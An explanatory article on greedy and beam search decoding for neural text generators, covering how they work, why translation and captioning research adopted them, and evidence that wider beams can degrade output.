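# Greedy and beam search in neural text generation: why they became the defaults, and the evidence on their shortcomings

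## What are greedy and beam search, and what are they trying to find?

Greedy search and beam search are procedures for producing text with a neural network, such as a translation system or a large language model. The network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate rule, the decoding method, turns those probabilities into a finished output. Greedy search takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search keeps several probable partial outputs at each step and chooses among them at the end. Both try to find the complete output with the highest probability under the model. They became the usual decoding methods in machine translation and image captioning from 2014 on, and greedy search is still a common setting for large language models. Over the same period, researchers found that highly probable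 text is often too short, repetitive or dull.

### How a model gives a probability to a text

The text generators discussed here work from left to right, starting from an input x, such as a German sentence to translate or a picture to caption. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to one. The vocabulary includes an end symbol, a special token that ends the output, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping at every step.

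The probability of a whole output follows from the chain rule of probability. For an output of T tokens, the last of which is the end symbol,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on the input and on all the tokens before it. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Every further token lowers the total, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative and, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. A partial output therefore always scores higher than any continuation of it. This makes some shortcuts in the search safe, but it also puts long outputs at a disadvantage.

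### The mode, and why nobody can simply look it up

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. For a text generator, the mode is the single most probable complete output, including the end symbol. Many papers call the search for it maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), an early paper on networks that turn one sequence into another, such as speech into text, describes the aim as finding the mode.

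Seeking the mode, the text the model considers most probable, makes sense if the model gives higher probability to better text, an assumption that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) state in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Training gives this assumption some support because it raises the probability of the human-written examples in the data. The assumption may not hold for the most probable texts, however, and much of the evidence against greedy and beam search concerns whether it does.

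Finding the mode by listing and comparing every possible output is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size in translation, there are 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne compare this with some 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. In a Markov model, an older kind of statistical model, the next word depends only on a small, fixed number of preceding words. The Viterbi algorithm can therefore find the mode exactly by merging all partial outputs that share the same recent words and keeping only the best of them. A neural generator conditions on the entire text so far, so two partial outputs that differ only in their first word may give quite different probabilities for what comes next, and a program cannot merge them.

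Theoretical results suggest that finding the most probable string is hard in general. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy et al., 2017) studies simple recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state. It proves that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every such network. If the probabilities of all finite strings add up to one, an algorithm exists, but the most probable string may be longer than any computable bound. With a polynomial limit on length, the problem is NP-complete, and even approximating the answer arbitrarily well is infeasible unless P = NP. The paper treats this as some justification for using greedy and beam search.

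Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, extended the hardness result beyond recurrent networks, to a general class of models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute. Their proof is short. It starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to m variables satisfies a logical formula, and builds a model whose mode contains the answer:

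1. The model writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. The bits stand for an assignment.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the end symbol follows with certainty. The output has probability 2⁻ᵐ.
3. If it does not, one of two filler tokens comes first, each with probability ½, and then the end symbol. Every such output has probability 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹, half as much.

So if any assignment satisfies the formula, the mode must contain one. A fast method for finding the mode of every such model would also solve SAT fast, and nobody knows how to do that. These results concern the worst case, so finding the mode of a particular translation model for a particular sentence may still be feasible. Stahlberg and Byrne found it for every sentence in a test set, using an exact search that is too slow for everyday use.

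### Greedy search

At each step, greedy search computes the model's next-token probabilities and appends the most probable token, without evaluating what could come after it. It repeats this with the longer text until the most probable token is the end symbol or the text reaches a length limit.

Greedy search runs the network once per token and scans the vocabulary for the highest score. For a 20-token output and 32,000 possible tokens, that means 640,000 scores. It is deterministic, so the same model and input yield the same text every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines. However, it can't revise a choice once made. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) notes that greedy search isn't guaranteed to find the mode, because each decision is only locally the best. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), a paper on translation,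 cites the same limitation, that greedy search explores only a single path, as the reason for using a beam.

### Beam search

Beam search explores k paths at once. The number k is the beam width (many papers say beam size), and each partial or complete output under consideration is a hypothesis. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with one empty hypothesis, whose log-probability is 0.
2. Extend every unfinished hypothesis with every token in the vocabulary. The score of each extension is the old score plus the log-probability of the new token. Leave any hypothesis that already ends with the end symbol as it is.
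3. Keep the k hypotheses with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stopping rule applies, then return the complete hypothesis with the highest score.

With k = 1, beam search is greedy search. With a beam wide enough to hold every hypothesis, it would be exhaustive search, which lists all outputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the number of operations in beam search as proportional to k × |V| × T, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and T the length of the output. Exhaustive search takes on the order of |V| to the power T. In the 20-token example, a beam of 5 has to score at most 3.2 million extensions, five times as many as greedy search, whereas exhaustive search would have to score 10⁹⁰ outputs. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, a beam of 100 was ten times slower than a beam of 10.

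Since scores only fall as a text grows, a program can avoid some of that work by extending the highest-scoring hypothesis first, whatever its length, and skipping those that are bound to drop out of the beam later. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) showed in *Best-First Beam Search* that this method returns the same top output as ordinary beam search. In translation, it ran roughly 30% faster, and about ten times faster with a beam of 500.

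Beam search is not guaranteed to find the mode either. If the mode's first token ranks below the top k, step 3 discards the mode immediately, and the search cannot recover it. Stahlberg and Byrne add that beam search never compares partial hypotheses of different lengths, which they count among the main reasons it misses the mode.

### A worked example

Suppose a model can write only very short English phrases. For the first token it gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.4 and the end symbol 0.1. After "the", the probabilities are 0.4 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "bird". After "a", they are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". After any noun the end symbol follows with certainty. There are six possible outputs:

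| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| the cat | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| the dog | 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.175 |
| the bird | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| a dog | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy search picks "the" first because it is the most probable first word, at 0.5. It then picks "cat" and returns "the cat", which has probability 0.20. The mode is "a cat", at 0.36, but greedy search can't reach it after choosing "the". In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this as the method's main drawback, because it can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one.

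Beam search with a beam of 2 avoids greedy search's mistake. After the first step, it keeps "the" (0.5) and "a" (0.4) and drops the empty output (0.1). The second step produces five extensions, and the best two are "a cat" (0.36) and "the cat" (0.20). Both then receive the end symbol, and the search returns "a cat". A program would use the natural logarithms of these probabilities as scores, about −1.02 for "a cat" and −1.61 for "the cat".

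### When beam search stops

Versions of beam search differ on when to stop. In Stahlberg and Byrne's version, the search ends as soon as the highest-scoring hypothesis in the beam is complete. If scores are plain log-probabilities, no other hypothesis in the beam can overtake it, because adding tokens never raises a score. The common textbook version continues until all k hypotheses are complete. This takes longer but returns the same output, as long as nothing else, such as a length correction, affects the score.

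Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that two widely used libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, follow a third rule, "first come, first served." When a hypothesis ends, the program moves it from the beam to a separate store and fills the vacant place with an unfinished one. The search stops once the store holds k complete hypotheses and discards any unfinished ones, even if one of them would have scored better. The beam width k therefore controls both how many paths the search follows and how long it runs.

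Kasai and colleagues ran both versions on the same trained models and got different results. In translation, the textbook version was slightly ahead in all eight language directions, by 0.1 to 0.7 points on COMET, an automatic quality score. In summarisation, it was clearly behind on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries, scoring 28.0 against 30.3 on one set of news articles and 33.1 against 34.4 on another. Greedy search, at 30.7 and 34.3, beat the textbook version on both sets. Kasai and colleagues also tried a "patience factor", a one-line change that makes the store larger or smaller than k. Translation improved when the search collected twice as many complete outputs before stopping, and summarisation improved when it collected half as many. A paper that reports only "beam search with width 5" therefore leaves out the stopping rule, which alone may account for a small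 gap between its results and another paper's.

### Sampling, temperature and truncation

The main alternative to searching for the mode is sampling, which draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities until it draws the end symbol. Sampling therefore returns each complete output with the probability the model assigns it. In the example above, it would return "a cat" in 36% of runs on average and an empty output in 10%.

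Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program divides every logit by the temperature and then applies softmax. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, values approaching 0 yield greedy search, and values above 1 bring the tokens' probabilities closer to equal. At a temperature of 0.5, the example's first-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it to 0 produces "the cat", the greedy output, rather than the mode.

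Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. (This k is unrelated to the beam width.) *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10 to write stories. The cut-off was used because unrestricted sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely word, and the model may then continue badly because its training did not include such mistakes.

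Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, replaces the fixed number of tokens with a fixed share of probability. It draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, again after rescaling. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it because the number of reasonable next words varies widely within a text. In the toy model, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps two nouns after either article. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 keeps "cat" and "dog" after "the", where their probabilities total 0.75, but only "cat" after "a", where its probability is 0.9. Wiher and colleagues used more realistic settings, k = 30 and p = 0.85, to compare decoding methods across five kinds of task.

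### Search errors, model errors and how researchers score output

A bad text can result from a search error or a model error. A search error occurs when the decoding method fails to find the mode. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, defines a model error as a case in which the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. In the example, greedy search makes a search error when it returns "the cat". If "the cat" is the correct translation, the model has also made an error by ranking "a cat" higher, and the search error masks it. A beam of 2 would fix the search error but return the wrong translation, "a cat". Better search therefore improves the output only to the extent that the model ranks better translations higher.

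To say whether an output got better or worse, translation researchers have long relied on BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It measures how far the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in one or more human reference translations. The calculation has three parts:

1. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, count what share of the sequences in the output also occur in a reference. A sequence earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without this cap, the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7.
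2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the output. Both lengths are totals over the whole test set.

BLEU originally ran from 0 to 1, but most later papers multiply it by 100. A perfect score is unrealistic even for people, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence. On the 100-point scale, one human translator in the original paper scored 34.7 against four reference translations and 25.7 against two. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of computing BLEU, mostly because researchers split and normalised the reference texts differently. Comparisons within one paper,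 where only the decoding method changes, are more reliable.

Papers on beam search often report the length ratio next to BLEU. This is the output's length divided by the reference's, so 1.0 means the right length overall and lower values mean the output is too short. The ratio helps explain the BLEU score because BLEU includes a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of output that is too short. At a length ratio of 0.5, the penalty multiplies the score by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so a system loses about 63% of its BLEU score even if every word it wrote was correct.

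## Why did translation and captioning researchers choose them?

Neural translation researchers inherited beam search from the statistical translation systems that neural networks replaced, and researchers on those systems had taken it from speech recognition. Captioning researchers then copied it from neural translation. Beam search also scored better than greedy search on the benchmarks of the time, usually by one to four BLEU points. Greedy search stayed in use because it was faster, and because one influential way of training caption models needed a repeatable output to compare against that was quick to compute.

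### From speech recognition to statistical translation

Beam search goes back to Harpy, a speech recogniser described in Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). In 1971, a group of scientists had proposed a five-year goal: a system that could follow connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and fewer than 10% errors of meaning. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy recounted how his group at Carnegie Mellon University reached that goal through a series of trial systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, pursued the most promising interpretation first. It ran quickly but got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, searched every path through a network of permitted pronunciations, so it was guaranteed to find the best match. It got 51% of sentences wrong but ran five to ten times slower than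 Hearsay-I.

Harpy used Dragon's network but was not guaranteed to find the best path. At each segment of the recording, it kept the best path so far and a "beam" of paths that scored nearly as well, and permanently discarded the rest, so the number of paths stayed manageable however long the speaker talked. On a task with 1,011 words, Harpy got 3% of the words and 5% of the meanings wrong, and it responded about ten times faster than the planners had expected. Reddy gave the search technique much of the credit.

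Machine translation had a similar search problem. The statistical systems of the 2000s scored an English sentence e as a translation of a foreign sentence f by multiplying p(f | e), which came from a table of phrase translations, by p(e), which came from a language model. The best translation was by definition the sentence with the highest score. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, looked for it with a beam search that they likened to one by Frederick Jelinek, a speech recognition researcher. It works as follows:

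1. Start with an empty English text and mark every foreign word as untranslated.
2. Pick a run of untranslated foreign words, look up an English phrase for it, and add the phrase to the end of the English text. Mark those foreign words as translated.
3. Put the new hypothesis in a stack with all the others that have translated the same number of foreign words.
4. In each stack, keep only the best hypotheses, up to the beam width. Rank them by their probability so far, combined with an estimate for the foreign words that remain.
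5. When no foreign words remain, return the most probable hypothesis.

Koehn and colleagues treated the beam width as a trade-off between speed and quality, and found a width of 100 sufficient because wider beams changed the translations of only a few sentences. At that width, their program translated 1,755 short sentences in about ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. Moses, a free toolkit that became one of the most popular phrase-based systems, kept 200 hypotheses per stack by default. *Source-Side Left-to-Right or Target-Side Left-to-Right?* (Chang and Collins, 2017) ran Moses with 100, and *When to Finish?* (Huang, Zhao and Ma, 2018) ran it with 70.

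These beams had to be fairly wide because the program could translate the foreign words in a great many orders. *Improvements in Dynamic Programming Beam Search for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Ney, 2008) found that, on a large Chinese–English task, a few alternatives were enough for word choice, but good translations required many for word order.

Koehn and Knowles (2017) wrote in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that a larger beam in these systems typically found translations with better model scores and better BLEU scores, though each increase in beam size helped less than the last. Translation researchers therefore had good reason to expect that a more thorough search would also give better text with neural networks.

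Neural beam search looks much like the older kind. Chang and Collins noted that Moses and most neural systems both build the translation from left to right. But the older method had safeguards that the simplest neural version lacks. A phrase-based hypothesis could not finish until it had covered every foreign word, whereas a neural model can output the end symbol at any step. The phrase-based score also included a factor for every English word, usually greater than 1, to encourage longer output. And the estimate in step 4 kept a hypothesis from ranking higher just because it had translated the easy words first. Neural researchers later had to add some of these safeguards back.

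### The first neural uses

In *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Alex Graves used beam search with a recurrent network that turned recordings of speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. He gave two advantages of using a beam to look for the most probable output. It works for outputs of any length, and it lets the user trade computing time against search accuracy.

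With a beam width of 4,000, Graves's network got 23.2% of phonemes wrong on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. This was the best result he knew of for a recurrent network. He reported no results for other widths, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the search. He named machine translation as a future task and thanked Ilya Sutskever, who would publish a neural translation system two years later, for discussions. In a follow-up paper, *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves and his colleagues applied the same beam search to a second type of speech network, where the search was faster and more effective than the best-first method researchers had previously used for such networks.

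In *High-dimensional sequence transduction*, Boulanger-Lewandowski, Bengio and Vincent (2012) compared beam search directly with greedy search, using a recurrent network trained to turn audio recordings of music into notes. At each time step, the network had to decide which of N notes were sounding, which gave 2ᴺ possible outputs, too many to list. For their main model, they therefore drew random samples and kept the most probable combinations as candidates for the beam. Beam search raised accuracy by 0.5% to 18% compared with greedy search.

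The wide range suggests that the benefit depended heavily on the model and the recording conditions. Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues also had a problem that text researchers would later encounter. On long pieces, the beam sometimes filled with paths that differed at only a few time steps, leaving no room for real alternatives. They tried restarting the search at intervals and removing similar paths, with moderate success.

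### Sutskever, Vinyals and Le's translation system

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) did the most to establish the recipe for text. The paper used two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks designed to retain information over long stretches of text, to translate English into French. One LSTM read the English sentence and condensed it into a fixed-length list of numbers. The other started from those numbers and wrote the French sentence one word at a time until it produced the end symbol.

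They trained the system on 12 million sentence pairs, adjusting it to raise the log-probability of the correct French sentence. For a new English sentence S, the aim was to find the most likely translation T under the trained model:

T̂ = arg max p(T | S)

They did not argue separately for this aim, which followed the training objective and which phrase-based researchers already shared. They pursued it with what they called a simple left-to-right beam search, acknowledging that the method was approximate but adding that it was "simple to implement."

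Their test used news articles from WMT'14, an annual translation competition. The table gives their main results and those of the phrase-based system they compared against. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks that make each prediction together.

| System | Beam width | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One LSTM, English in normal order | 12 | 26.17 |
| One LSTM, English reversed | 12 | 30.59 |
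| Ensemble of five, English reversed | 1 (greedy) | 33.00 |
| Ensemble of two, English reversed | 12 | 33.27 |
| Phrase-based system | – | 33.30 |
| Ensemble of five, English reversed | 2 | 34.50 |
| Ensemble of five, English reversed | 12 | 34.81 |

Sutskever and colleagues noted that their system did well even with greedy search (a beam of 1) and that a beam of 2 gave most of the benefit of beam search. A beam of 12 scored 1.81 points higher than greedy search, and a beam of 2 scored 1.50 points higher.

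The small gain mattered to the paper's main claim, that a purely neural system had for the first time beaten a phrase-based one by a sizeable margin on a large translation task. The same five networks would have finished 0.30 points behind the phrase-based system with greedy search, but a beam of 2 put them 1.20 points ahead.

Other changes raised the score far more. Reversing the order of the English words, which brought the start of each sentence closer to the start of its translation, added more than four points. So did using five networks instead of one. Sutskever and colleagues also pointed out that five networks with a beam of 2 need less computation than one network with a beam of 12, since they evaluate ten hypotheses in total at each step instead of twelve. The five networks still scored almost four points higher, so adding models was a better use of computing power than widening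 the beam.

In a second experiment, the LSTMs helped to rank 1,000 candidate translations that the phrase-based system had produced for each sentence. This raised the score to 36.5, higher than the LSTMs reached when they generated translations themselves. A perfect ranking, made using the reference translations, would have scored about 45, so the lists already contained much better translations that the systems failed to rank first.

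Other neural translation papers of that year used the same approach. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) used a beam of 10 and discarded any hypothesis that contained an unknown word. It traced the method to Graves and to Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues, and noted that Sutskever's group had found it effective for translation. It also divided each score by the length of the translation, to stop the model from favouring short ones. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), which introduced the attention mechanism that later systems built on, defines translation, from a probabilistic point of view, as finding the target sentence with the highest conditional probability.

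### Captions as translations of images

Before 2014, many captioning programs detected the objects in a picture and fitted their names into sentence templates. Others picked the best match from a stock of existing captions. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, instead used the new translation design. Oriol Vinyals had also worked on the translation system with Sutskever and Le, and the paper describes captioning as "translating" an image into its description. A convolutional network, a type suited to images, replaced the LSTM that read the source sentence, and another LSTM wrote the caption. Training maximised the probability of the human caption given the picture, just as it had maximised the probability of the human translation given the source sentence.

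Vinyals and colleagues described generating captions from the trained model by sampling or by beam search, which they said better approximates the most probable caption. They used beam search with a width of 20 in their experiments and reported that greedy search lowered their results by 2 BLEU points on average.

This figure supports beam search over greedy search but doesn't show how beam search compares with sampling. It is also hard to compare with the translation results, because most captioning papers of the time reported BLEU-1, which counts only single words, and because a caption has many acceptable wordings. In a 2016 follow-up, the same team got its best captions with a beam width of 3 rather than the earlier 20.

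The paper also gives some support for trusting the model's probabilities. The team chose between versions of the model by perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of human captions are under the model (lower is better), and observed that perplexity and BLEU were fairly well correlated. This suggests that models that predict human captions better tend to write better ones. It does not show that the more probable of two captions from a single model is the better one, which is the assumption behind searching for the mode.

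Other captioning researchers made similar choices. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2015) presented word-by-word sampling and greedy search as the basic ways to write a caption, and added that a beam, of width 7 for example, could improve the results in practice. Samy Bengio and three colleagues, whose entry won a large captioning competition that year, wrote in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that finding the most probable sequence took too much computation, so they used beam search. None of these captioning papers treated decoding as a research question, and each gave it only a sentence or a short paragraph and spent the rest on the model.

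### Why neural beams were narrower

Beams in phrase-based translation held 100 or 200 hypotheses per stack, and Graves's held 4,000. Beams in neural translation and captioning were smaller, usually holding between 2 and 20, mostly because of the computation required.

Bengio and his colleagues gave the technical reason, which is that a program using a recurrent network cannot merge partial outputs as it can with a Markov model, or as Koehn and colleagues' phrase-based program did. Each partial output therefore needs its own copy of the network's state and its own run of the network at each step. They wrote that a program can therefore keep very few partial outputs.

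Larger models made this worse. Graves's speech network had about 261,000 weights and chose among 40 outputs at each step. Each of Sutskever's LSTMs had 384 million weights, nearly 1,500 times as many, and chose among 80,000 words. With a beam of 12, each LSTM had to score 960,000 possible extensions for every word of French.

Later guidance also gave computation as the main consideration. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) explains that practitioners keep the beam small as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and cites an experiment in which widths of 5 to 10 worked best. *Beam search*, a page in the documentation of the widely used translation toolkit OpenNMT, similarly advises that the toolkit's small default width is often enough. Narrow beams probably had the unintended effect of keeping early researchers within the range where more search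 still helped, so the first results gave little warning of what wider beams would do.

### Why greedy search survived

Greedy search stayed in use even though beam search scored higher, and the simplest reason is speed. Each extra hypothesis in the beam adds computation, which matters for a service that translates millions of sentences. Greedy search also takes no extra work to provide, because in OpenNMT and most other toolkits the user gets it by setting the beam width to 1.

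The loss in quality was also something that training could reduce. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small translation model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the teacher on human translations in the usual way.
2. Translate all the source sentences in the training data with the teacher, using beam search.
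3. Train the student on the teacher's translations instead of the human ones.

The student in effect learns to write what beam search would have found. Kim and Rush's best student scored 4.2 BLEU points higher with greedy search, and 1.7 points higher with beam search, than a model of the same size trained on human translations. Beam search's advantage over greedy search was therefore 2.5 points smaller for the student than for that model. The student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, and the method seemed to remove the need for beam search even when Kim and Rush applied it to the teacher itself.

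Their explanation was that the teacher's translations are more uniform than human ones. Human translators render the same phrase in many ways, so a model trained on their work has to spread its probability over all of these. A student trained only on the teacher's translations puts much more probability on a single output, which greedy search can then find easily. Beam search is still needed to produce the teacher's translations, but it runs once over the training data instead of every time a user requests a translation.

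In captioning, greedy search also became part of training. In *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a model directly on CIDEr, a score for how well a caption agrees with several human captions of the same picture. CIDEr judges complete captions, so it provides no direct signal about individual words. A common solution is to sample a caption, score it, and make it more probable if the score is good. This requires a baseline to determine what counts as a good score for that picture. Earlier methods often trained a second network to estimate one.

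Rennie and colleagues used the model's own greedy caption. For each picture, the program samples a caption, produces another with greedy search, and scores both. It then changes the model in proportion to

(score of the sampled caption − score of the greedy caption) × gradient of log p(sampled caption)

Training raises the probability of a sample that scores higher than the greedy caption and lowers it if the sample scores lower. Greedy search suits this role because it requires only one more run of the model and no second network. Subtracting the greedy caption's score makes the training signal less noisy, and it doesn't bias the signal because the greedy caption doesn't depend on the random sample. The greedy caption is also what the model would produce in use, so training rewards only the samples that improve on current behaviour.

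The method raised the best CIDEr score on the official test server of COCO, the standard captioning benchmark, from 104.9 to 114.7. Rennie and colleagues found it highly effective to train on CIDEr this way and then caption new pictures with greedy search. As with distillation, the result depended on changing the model to suit the decoding method, which training only to predict human text does not do.

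### The reasons researchers gave

The main argument for beam search was that it improved evaluation scores. Ranzato and colleagues explained in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that a beam finds sequences with higher model scores, which often do better on the final measure of quality too. Huang and colleagues cited that paper for gains over greedy search, using a beam of 10, of 2.2 BLEU points in translation and 3.5 ROUGE-2 points in summarisation. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs an output shares with a human summary. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), a large comparison of design choices, found consistent gains of more than one BLEU point and called a well-tuned beam search crucial.

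Huang and colleagues also ran their own comparison on Chinese-to-English translation. Greedy search scored 29.2 BLEU and a beam of 5 scored 33.2. The gain looks unusually large partly because they used four reference translations per sentence, which generally raises BLEU scores. Moses, a phrase-based system trained on the same million sentence pairs, scored 30.1. As in Sutskever's experiment, the neural system scored lower than the phrase-based one when it used greedy search and higher when it used a narrow beam. Researchers trying to show that neural translation worked therefore had a strong practical reason to use beam search.

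All these experiments compare beam search with greedy search, and most use narrow beams. They show that keeping a few hypotheses works better than keeping one. Because both methods look for the most probable text, comparing them can't settle whether that is the right thing to look for.

Researchers also gave simplicity as a reason. Beam search takes a page of code or less, works with any model that predicts one token at a time, and requires no change to training. The amount of computation, which Graves discussed, is also simple to adjust because a single number controls it.

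Researchers also presented the search for the most probable output as the natural counterpart of training, which raises the probability of correct outputs. Sutskever and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues both went from describing training to describing the search in a sentence or two. In *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016), Wiseman and Rush agreed that a simple beam search had proven effective in practice, but warned of a possible mismatch with training. During training, the model predicts each word after a correct beginning, whereas during the search it has to continue and compare beginnings it wrote itself, some of which are wrong. Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues had similarly worried in 2012 that a music model trained on correct histories might not recover from its own mistakes.

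### Reasons that can only be inferred

The other likely reasons are inferences from the circumstances. The researchers did not offer them as arguments, and the evidence for them is indirect.

Habit is the best-supported explanation. The people, tools and test sets of neural translation overlapped with those of earlier fields. Graves discussed his work with Sutskever, Sutskever's group compared its system with a phrase-based one, and Philipp Koehn, who had helped design the phrase-based beam search, later studied neural systems. In 2017, Koehn and Knowles listed beam search among the default settings of their neural toolkit. OpenNMT also made it the default, so researchers who left either toolkit's settings unchanged used beam search. Google kept it too, with corrections to the score, in the system described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016).

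Textbooks and citations had a similar effect. *Dive into Deep Learning* teaches greedy search first, then beam search as the standard method in practice. *Cascaded Beam Search* (2023), a paper on making translations use prescribed terms, calls beam search the de facto standard in machine translation, citing Lowerre and Sutskever. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used approach and also traces it to Lowerre's thesis, fifty years earlier. Beam search may have remained the default because it continued to work well for translation, so these examples don't prove that habit kept better methods out.

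The way researchers scored their systems probably also favoured greedy and beam search. A standard BLEU test scores only one output per input, so a system that could produce ten different good translations gets no credit for the other nine. A random sample will sometimes include an odd word choice that lowers the score, and Ott and colleagues later found that sampled translations scored well below those from beam search. Such a test favours a method that reliably returns one safe output, whatever users might have preferred. The effect would be weaker in translation, where users usually want a single answer, than in captioning, where a picture has many good descriptions.

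Greedy and beam search also give repeatable results, which makes models easier to compare, though it does not make the text any better. Because both methods are deterministic, a researcher who changes the model and sees the score rise by half a point knows that decoding added no random variation. With sampling, part of the difference could be luck, and a fair comparison would need several runs of each system. That would have been a real drawback in 2014, when a single translation model could take ten days to train and researchers competed over gains of a point or less.

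## Why can a wider beam give worse output?

A wider beam usually finds text to which the model gives a higher probability, but translations and captions tend to get worse once the beam grows beyond a certain width. Researchers often call this decline the "beam search curse." In translation, the main cause is that wider beams return shorter output, but quality also falls for reasons unrelated to length. A wide beam keeps improbable openings that a narrow one would discard, and some of them lead to text that is easy to predict but wrong, such as a copy of the source sentence.

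### Where quality peaks

Koehn and Knowles tested whether wider beams helped neural translation as reliably as they had helped phrase-based systems. They used systems that researchers in Edinburgh had built for eight language pairs in the 2016 WMT competition. In almost every pair, quality peaked at some width and then fell as the beam grew. The best width was 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian.

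Koehn and Knowles also tried length normalisation, which divides each output's log-probability by its length. This raised the peak quality in five of the eight language pairs, and the best beam width was between 30 and 50 in almost all eight, but quality still fell at larger widths. They named shorter translations as the main cause, as did two papers from 2018, one by Yang, Huang and Ma and one by Murray and Chiang. The decline that remained after normalisation could mean that dividing by length is an imperfect correction, or that there are other causes as well, and later experiments found several.

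In image captioning, quality peaked at a much narrower beam. Vinyals and colleagues had at first tried only widths of 1 and 20. When they tested several widths for the 2015 COCO captioning competition, they were surprised that 3 gave the best CIDEr score. Narrowing the beam from 20 to 3 added more than 2 points of BLEU-4, the standard form of BLEU, which was about as much as they gained from a better image network. It also raised their CIDEr score more than any other single change.

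Vinyals and colleagues reasoned that a wider beam should always help if the model is well trained and its probabilities agree with human judgement. To explain the result, they suggested that the model may have overfitted, learning its training captions too closely, or that the training objective may not match what people consider a good caption.

They had some evidence of overfitting. With a beam of 20, 80% of the generated captions repeated captions in the training data, compared with 60% for a beam of 3. They concluded that a narrow beam limits overfitting by adding some noise to the search. But these figures don't rule out the other explanation, that a stock caption that loosely fits many pictures can be very probable without being the best description of any of them.

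### Copied source sentences

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) traced part of the problem in translation to errors in the training data. Large translation datasets include text collected automatically from the web, and some of the resulting "translations" just repeat the source sentence. Ott and colleagues counted a sentence pair as a copy if at least half of the different words in the two sentences appeared in both. By that measure, 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard datasets, English–German and English–French, were copies.

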